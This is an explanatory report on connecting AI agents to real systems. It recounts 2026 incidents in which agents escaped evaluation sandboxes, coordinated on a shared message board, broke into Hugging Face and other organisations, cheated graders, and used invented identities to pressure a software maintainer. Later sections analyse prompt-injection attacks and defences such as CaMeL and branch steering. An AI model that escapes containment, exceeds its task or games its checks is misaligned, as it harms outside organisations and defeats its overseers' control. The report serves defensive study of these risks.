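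At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar break-ins to Australian government services and found none. This result is better evidence of how often such break-ins happen than any single case, but the search covered only one kind of target and would have missed any break-in its method could not detect.

Evidence about publicly available agents is thinner. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a Reuters report that Meta's agent Muse had read an employee's private Signal messages without permission. Meta called such events isolated and said that in several other worrying reports the agent had hallucinated the actions. The article also cites a finding by NewCore, which sells security for agents, that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach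 applications on employees' accounts. All the attempts failed. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

### Hugging Face

Most of the serious break-ins happened during cyber evaluations, in which testers ask a model to attack something, often with reduced safeguards so they can measure its full capability. A model in such a test is supposed to attack, so its error is choosing a target outside the exercise, not failing to refuse. These cases are therefore evidence mainly about containment, meaning the limits outside the model, and about whether models stay within the scope of a task.

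The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped the sandboxes, used a shared software service as a message board and searched other companies' systems for solutions. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

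Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

Tasks that the agents couldn't solve seem to have been a major cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before then, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

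About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. Because the agents influenced one another, this 58% share isn't the probability that any one agent would join an attack. One agent stopped after reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead. The other agent had no authority to give permission, so this resembles the confusion about sources that makes prompt injection possible. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

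OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team repaired the affected service without realising how the agents had been using it. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July then led OpenAI to discover its own agents' role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

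A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning might have helped, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, and published its full findings on 26 August. Three people conducted the independent investigation at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period under review, 7 to 13 July, which excludes the first signs in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network.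 That attack ended on 19 July with full administrator access to a research cluster.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

At the end of July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organisations during cyber evaluations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that the incidents dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

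Some of the models in these later disclosures didn't have to break out of isolation, unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at a security vendor, explains that configuration errors had left routes to the internet open, while the models' instructions described a simulation.

A similar case at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Testers invented a target for a hacking exercise and told the model that it had no internet access. The target's name happened to match a real web address, and the test environment had accidentally been connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the model exploited the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Given what the model had been told,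 this was within its instructions. Closing the network connection would have prevented the incident, while training the model to respect the limits of a task more strictly might not have.

### The September training run

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California's complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

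In its August account of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said that for the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It isn't clear whether the September alert was in this class. If it was, and the complaint is accurate, the response took about four times as long as the procedure allowed. Better detection can't prevent harm from an agent that acts in minutes if staff take hours to decide to stop it. OpenAI also wrote in August that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

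### Tests that count the uneventful runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident while testing seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

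AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so this wasn't an escape. It hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. Some prompts contained an error that made the task seem impossible to complete within its scope, but agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

The average was 8%, but rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took all the others, so it must account for nine of the 10 runs with such actions, or 21% of its 43 runs. The other five models had no such runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model with no such actions in nine runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

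Even these figures should be read with caution because the runs affected one another. Agents left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Without that earlier run, Sol's run might have passed without incident.

AISI later studied such behaviour in a full simulation, where an agent couldn't reach real people. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test counted completed attacks, so a model can score higher because it is more skilled, more willing to leave its task, or both. Astra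 nevertheless behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions evidently depends on the task, so a rate from a hacking exercise can't be assumed to apply to office work.

The safeguards around the model also matter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to use the July incidents to predict what ordinary customers will experience. Still, a hundredfold reduction from 10% would leave one failure in 1,000 runs, and the Medicare agent was doing ordinary work without the usual public protections.

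OpenAI found that in everyday coding, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, including by taking actions nobody requested, though the company describes the absolute rates as low. GPT-5.6 was somewhat worse in this respect even though it is more capable and its defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had received more work than ever.

OpenAI also tests for the kind of mistake that Replit's agent made, by placing a user's changes and data where the model might overwrite them during a task. It gave earlier models additional instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without needing those instructions, so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and equalled it on a combined measure that also required finishing the task.

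## Why unreliable output control argues against tight coupling

Replit's agent could delete a customer's live database because its command took effect before anyone could object. If the platform had held the command until the customer approved it, the same mistake by the model would have done no harm. The general argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a disallowed output.
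2. Once a model is connected to certain systems, some disallowed outputs cause serious harm.
3. Tight coupling removes most of the chance to catch such an output before it takes effect.
4. The coupling should therefore be no tighter than the model's demonstrated reliability and the reversibility of its actions allow.

The word "demonstrated" matters because an operator can only act on the evidence, even though a model may be more reliable than anyone has shown. The conclusion also assumes that the benefits of a tighter connection don't outweigh the harm it allows, and most of the serious objections are to this assumption.

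### Perrow's account of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. The book made coupling central to the study of accidents. In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, steps have to follow a fixed order, and there is little spare time, material or staff to absorb a mistake. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or find a substitute.

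Perrow's other concept is interactive complexity, which a system has if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department rarely stops another from teaching. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in such systems, because small failures will sometimes combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices help less than one might hope, since each adds new ways for parts to interact.

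Giving a language model tools tends to increase both properties. Any text the model reads may influence how it uses any of its tools, so a marketing email can affect a payment system even though no engineer planned a link between them. The agent may also act within seconds. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, gives an invented example. Several tightly coupled agents plan a task, look up information and carry out the plan. A small flaw makes them keep replanning and handing work to one another until they run short of computing resources. Some then produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

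Perrow's critics reply that well-run organisations operate tightly coupled systems safely. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes land about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck. Crews train constantly, several people watch each critical step, and even the most junior sailor may stop a landing. Commercial aviation is probably the best evidence for this view, because it is tightly coupled and complex but has very few fatal accidents. Other critics object that Perrow never explained how to measure coupling or complexity, which makes it easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

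The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, which seemed to favour the critics, but he found many near misses, including some that safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a military base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

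The critics are right that tight coupling doesn't make disaster certain within any useful period. But the organisations they admire had years to learn how their equipment fails, and aviation also benefits from thorough public accident investigations. Companies replace language models every few months, nobody can fully explain why a model refuses or complies, and few public accounts of agent incidents include the root cause. Good management may eventually make tightly coupled agents safe, but managers don't yet have the knowledge that made this possible elsewhere.

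### A thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and makes a harmful mistake once in every 10,000 actions, or 36.5 times a year. If a separate check catches 99% of the harmful actions before they take effect, about 0.4 a year get through. If the inputs that cause the agent's mistakes often cause the check to fail too, so that it misses a fifth of the harmful actions, about 7 a year get through.

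A company could easily mistake a weaker check for a stronger one. A check might catch 99% of the errors that testers make up but only 80% of an agent's own errors, which will be concentrated in the most confusing cases.

How serious these numbers are depends on the kind of harm. The table gives the expected annual loss if every harmful action were of the same kind.

| Harmful action | Loss each time | No check | Check misses a fifth | Check misses 1% |
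|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support request sent to the wrong department | $10 | $365 | $73 | $4 |
| Payment to the wrong account | $5,000 | $182,500 | $36,500 | $1,825 |
| Permanent loss of business records | $2 million | $73 million | $14.6 million | $730,000 |

For misdirected support requests, any check would probably cost more than it saved. For lost records, even the better check leaves about a 31% chance of at least one loss within a year and about a 97% chance within ten years. These losses would average $730,000 a year, but a company that couldn't survive a single $2 million loss can't treat that average as an ordinary expense.

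Being able to reverse mistakes can reduce losses more than checking for them. If the company can recover 95% of mistaken payments in full, at a cost of $50 each, the average loss per mistake falls from $5,000 to about $298. The yearly loss without any check is then about $10,900, less than a third of the loss with the weaker check and no recovery. But recovery only works if someone notices the mistake before the recipient withdraws the money, so it also requires slack.

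Harmful actions may also come one after another, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could repeat the mistake about 83 times if it takes someone two hours to stop it.

All these figures apply only if nobody is attacking the agent. An attacker can look for an email that makes the agent pay a stranger far more often than the average of one in 10,000, say half the time. Sending that email ten times gives a 99.9% chance of at least one payment. The attacker also chooses the action, so the loss may be close to the worst that the agent's permissions allow. The attacker can look for wording that fools the check as well. The company therefore learns more about its risk from attackers by asking what the agent is able to do than by looking at its average error rate.

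### The targets of safety engineering

Engineers have long set numerical reliability targets for systems whose failure can kill people. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor, and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that work continuously or must act more than once a year, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. Aviation authorities expect each kind of system failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

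| System | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | over 11 years |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | over 114 years |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | over 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | over 11,400 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | about 10⁻⁹ or less | over 114,000 years of flight |
| Example agent without a check | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 10 days |
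| Example agent with the 99% check | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 years |

Even with the better check, the agent fails about four times as often as the standard's least demanding level allows. The comparison isn't fair, though, because some of the agent's harmful actions, such as misdirecting a support request, are not dangerous as the standard defines the term.

Published failure rates for real models are even harder to compare with these targets. OpenAI's estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns is a rate per turn, so the rate per hour depends on how much the model is used. It would be about 10⁻⁴ violations per hour at one turn an hour, and almost 10⁻¹ at 1,000 turns an hour. The estimate also covers offensive text, while the engineering targets cover failures that put people in danger, and a model could often produce one kind of failure but rarely the other.

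Failure-rate targets work best for hardware, where parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. A software fault causes the same failure whenever the triggering input arrives, so the failure rate depends on how often that happens. Both IEC 61508 and aviation rules therefore require strict methods for specifying, writing and checking software, and the methods get stricter where failure would be worse. Testing alone couldn't confirm that software meets the aviation target, since that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Language models mostly lack the evidence that these methods supply, because their developers train the behaviour and can't trace it to a specification.

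Aviation rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe, and this requirement applies more directly to agents. If one misleading email can lead an agent to take a catastrophic action, the system doesn't meet the requirement, whatever its average failure rate.

### One model in many places

A company that assesses only its own agent will miss a danger that arises when many companies use the same model. Suppose 10,000 companies use one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one that year, at different times, and specialists can help them one by one. If all the failures have one cause, such as a newly discovered prompt injection, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 10,000 companies have a failure together. The expected number of failures is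 the same, but nobody keeps enough specialists to help 10,000 companies at once.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The update reached customers quickly because security software is supposed to react quickly to new threats.

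Shared models create a similar risk. An attacker who develops an injection against one company's agent may be able to reuse it on thousands of other agents built on the same model, and some attack strategies in Gray Swan's competition even worked on models from different developers. A developer's update can change the behaviour of every customer's agent on the same day. Developers can also withdraw a model. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost it at once, and a business with no other way to do the work would have had to stop.

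Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of redundancy. Engineers often estimate this with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If each of two components fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is about

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0, both fail once in 10,000 cases. With β = 0.1, they fail about once in 930 cases, and with β = 0.5, about once in 200. Two agents built on the same model might have a high β, because an input that confuses one is likely to confuse the other. ASD and its partners recommend that redundant agents check each other's outputs and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This advice is much weaker if the agents share a model, which the recommendations don't address.

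### What authorities advise

Government agencies have reached conclusions close to the argument against tight coupling, particularly for operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

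It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. It also lists a greater risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" as a possible effect.

The guidance accepts some uses of AI in industry. It notes that companies typically use small predictive models near the machinery, for example to detect signs of wear, and language models in their business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant. It advises operators to send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network, to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep the plant able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It warns that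 when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Manual operation may become a less reliable fallback over time. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. The system would then be more tightly coupled to the AI, even if no one had changed the equipment, because staff could no longer take over.

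In May 2026, ASD, CISA and their partners issued guidance that extends much of this thinking to agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December document for OT. The May guidance is broader in one respect, since it says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also tells them to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Until standards and testing methods mature, ASD and its partners want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

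US agencies issued more voluntary guidance in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents with rogue agents. Neither set of recommendations is a new version of the OT guidance. The NSA also published advice on OT in national security and defence. It warned that AI exposes these systems to new risks and new opportunities for disruption, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

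Official advice doesn't independently prove that the argument is sound. Security agencies get blamed for accidents and gain little when a factory becomes more efficient, so they have reason to be cautious. Companies also contributed to the December guidance. Some, such as BP, could gain from using AI in their plants, while others, such as Nozomi Networks and Fortinet, sell protection against the risks the guidance describes.

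### How far agents are already connected

Practice seems to follow this advice less closely in finance than in industry. AISI examined more than 1,000 public finance-related servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy by what they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new servers increasingly let agents carry out transactions, such as asset transfers and trades, as well as read and analyse data. The sharpest rise came in the last month. AISI counted only public listings and didn't verify the publishers' claims, so the trend reflects what developers were offering and doesn't measure how much money agents moved.

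Industrial operators appear more cautious. *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reports that a survey by the IT company Advania found AI still has very little independent role in managing industrial networks. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's network business, knew of no Finnish operational technology environment where AI changes the network without a person's approval. He thinks AI must be able to reverse its own bad decisions before companies let it make changes alone, and he expects them to loosen the limits gradually as it proves reliable.

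Suppliers are preparing for that step. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents for industrial plants that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies say that staff will keep control of critical decisions. How much protection this gives depends on which decisions they call critical, because a person has time to reject an action that an agent only recommends, but may not have time to stop one that it initiates.

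### People make mistakes too

Companies already let fallible people control important systems. Fraudsters trick employees into making payments, and a tired engineer can delete a database. If an agent makes mistakes less often than the person it replaces, refusing to connect it could make things worse.

Suppose a clerk takes 50 actions a day and makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000. The clerk would take about 18 harmful actions a year, half as many as the example agent. But the agent does the work of 20 clerks, who would together take 365. For the same work, the agent takes a tenth as many harmful actions, which is a strong reason to use it if nothing else changes.

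Other things usually do change. Twenty clerks won't all fall for the same email on the same morning, and someone would probably notice an attacker who tried a thousand versions of it on them. Companies also don't trust people as much as the objection suggests. Lindfors says that in many critical environments a second expert must check a change before anyone makes it, and he wants comparable controls for AI. The comparison with people therefore supports giving an agent the limits a person in the same job would have, adjusted for its speed and for weaknesses it shares with other agents.

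### Ordinary software is unproven too

Banks and power stations already run on conventional software, most of which no one has proved correct, and Littlewood and Strigini's warning about relying on tests was originally about such software. But engineers can inspect a conventional program, keep its safety-critical part small and fix a fault once they find it, and they often avoid relying on the program alone.

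The history of ordinary software supports the argument against tight coupling more than it weakens it. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its manufacturer had removed the independent hardware interlocks of an earlier model, the Therac-20, and relied on software to prevent such doses. Investigators later found one of the same software faults in the Therac-20, where the interlocks had kept it from injuring anyone. Without interlocks, the Therac-25 was coupled to its software tightly enough for the fault to kill patients.

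### The cost of slower defence

A stronger objection is that loose coupling can itself be dangerous. Criminals and state-sponsored groups now use agents to attack computer networks. In November 2026, CISA warned that these tools let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but don't change their basic techniques (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In a laboratory copy of a factory network, an AI model took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer defences to the control zone (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, 2026).

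Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds, but people can still spend an hour deciding whether to take a production system offline. The article also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which counts human approval chains among the hardest gaps for defenders to close.

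This shows that a rule requiring human approval for everything would be a mistake, but the coupling argument doesn't require such a rule. Many defensive actions are limited and easy to undo. Let C be the cost of isolating a computer by mistake and L the extra loss from leaving a real intruder on it until a person decides. Automatic isolation is worthwhile if the probability of an intrusion is greater than

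C / (C + L)

If C is $500 and L is $200,000, isolation pays when that probability is above about 0.25%. If isolation would stop a production line at a cost of $1 million, the probability has to exceed 83%. A detector good enough to justify disconnecting an office laptop could therefore be far too unreliable to justify shutting down a plant.

Defenders can also decide how to respond before an attack. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation, and MeriTalk adds that CISA wants organisations to name the people who may contain an attack. Organisations could also approve some reversible actions in advance and let software carry them out. The software needn't be a language model, since a fixed rule can disconnect a computer. Where an agent's judgement would help, ASD (2026) encourages organisations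 to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they expand the agent's autonomy and privileges.

Automatic defence also gives attackers a new target. Someone who can imitate the signs of an intrusion may get the defender's agent to disconnect healthy machines. An operator who bases the formula's probability on past alerts underestimates this danger, because attackers can trigger false alerts whenever it helps them.

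### When modest reliability is enough

Much of the work companies want agents to do is neither dangerous nor irreversible. An agent that drafts letters for a person to edit can make a mistake every day and still save time. Such uses are consistent with the argument against tight coupling, because the acceptable degree of coupling depends on the possible harm.

It is hard to judge in advance which tasks are harmless. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a report about a user who asked an assistant to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant booked further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never agreed to the risk, and few people would have considered booking a gym class irreversible.

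A harmless component can also become dangerous when a company connects it to something else. In another invented case from the May 2026 guidance, a company gives an agent broad access to its contracts, email and financial systems to manage purchases. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action. An assessment of the tool alone would have found little risk, so the company would have needed to repeat the assessment when it connected the tool to an agent that could spend money.

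## System designs that limit what a bad output can do

Suppose a company has an agent that reads and pays the invoices its suppliers email. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to pay a stranger or email out the company's contracts. A dishonest supplier could bill for goods it never delivered. The agent could also misread $1,250.00 as $125,000. Training and classifiers make such failures rarer, and engineers can also design the rest of the system so that a bad output does less damage.

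### Restricted outputs

The company can require every output to have a fixed format: an action, a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Software can enforce this through constrained decoding. Before drawing each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. Unlike ordinary sampling, this rules out every output outside the format, whatever the prompt. The company can also allow only three actions (pay, hold or ask a person) and limit each payment to $5,000.

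The format should leave out the bank account. If the payment software looks up the account in the company's own supplier records, no text in an invoice can make the agent pay a stranger. The value limit would block the $125,000 payment.

These restrictions guarantee the form of an output but not that the agent has judged well. With 200 suppliers and any amount up to $5,000 in whole cents, the agent can still choose among 100 million possible payments, and at most one of them is right for a given invoice. It could pay the wrong supplier, or pay a listed supplier for goods that never arrived.

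Trusted records can narrow the choice further. Many accounting departments use a "three-way match", which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. If the payment software pays only when all three agree, a bad judgement by the agent can do little harm. But an emergency plumber's bill has no purchase order, so someone still has to decide whether to pay it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, the action-selector pattern. The model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results, so text returned by a tool can't influence it. This suits a customer-service chatbot that sends people to the right page, but not an invoice agent, which has to read what suppliers send.

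### Keeping instructions apart from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe several ways to approach this.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any invoices. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a call that emails out contracts, but it can still change the amount of a planned payment.

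The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model with no tools. In one example, an agent searches for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. Each isolated model reports only whether its file contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause itself to be wrongly included, but it can't make the agent send other files. Another pattern, context minimization, protects against the user by removing the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its reply.

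The programmer Simon Willison proposed a more flexible design, the "dual LLM" pattern, in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by placeholder names, such as AMOUNT for the size of a payment, and ordinary software fills in the value when it makes the payment.

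If an instruction to email out the contracts reaches only the quarantined model, that model can't carry it out because it can't send email. An instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false amount, which the privileged model will pass on without seeing.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which adds checks on the data. Suppose a manager asks the agent to pay the invoice that Northfield Paper sent today.

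1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Northfield's account and sends the payment. It hasn't seen the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the invoice, it labels the text with its origin and with the people allowed to read it.
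3. The quarantined model extracts the amount and returns it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter carries the labels forward. The amount came from the invoice, so it gets the invoice's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample policy for payments, which in slightly simplified notation is

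always: send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

This would stop a payment to an account number that an attacker planted. But it would also block the legitimate payment to Northfield, because the amount comes from an email. The company could take the amount from its purchase order instead, or have a person approve the payment. It could also allow amounts from invoices, but then a false amount would pass the check too.

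CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a policy requires approval before a payment and the program has no approval step, the system rejects the program and can send it back to the privileged model for repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in its analysis, so it may reject some safe programs.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and a fixed set of prompt injections. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and none of the kinds of injection it is meant to stop succeeded.

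Later tests by other researchers found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the system completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have contributed to the low score.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the test closest to the invoice agent, which ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% of task runs with one model and 71% with another when its policy checks were off, but 37.5% with either model when they were on. In this test, the policies blocked much of the useful work. The sample is small, but this is plausible because many banking tasks require the agent to act on information from outside.

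Real work may be even harder for defended agents. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require them to adapt as they go. With every defence it tested, GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended.

### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose security properties they established with a computer-checked proof. Randori's plan can allow certain untrusted data to be used in a payment, but only if that permission is set before the agent reads any of the data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

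Both failures happened on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent did what the user asked. Garby and colleagues argue that no system that relies on where data came from can solve this, because a real bill and a false one can come from the same place. CaMeL's guarantee also excludes this case. An invoice agent faces this problem with every invoice, so the company still needs purchase orders or a person's judgement to check them.

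The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a manager pastes text from an email into a request, CaMeL may treat an attacker's instructions as the manager's own. Someone also has to label data and write policies correctly. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that CaMeL and most similar defences assume that tools work as described. A payment tool that secretly changes the recipient would send money to the wrong person even if the plan were correct.

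The interpreter can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret condition makes the program change it, but not if the condition makes the program leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret even though it is still treated as public. CaMeL is also not designed to stop harm that lies only in text, such as an injection that makes the agent's summary of an invoice misleading.

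An attacker may be able to exploit actions already in the plan. Suppose the plan tells the agent to pay overdue invoices immediately and hold all others for review. A supplier can avoid the review by marking an invoice as overdue. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen. It succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain two-model design, compared with 94.4% against a standard agent. When they fixed in advance which inputs and destinations each branch of the plan could use, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness.

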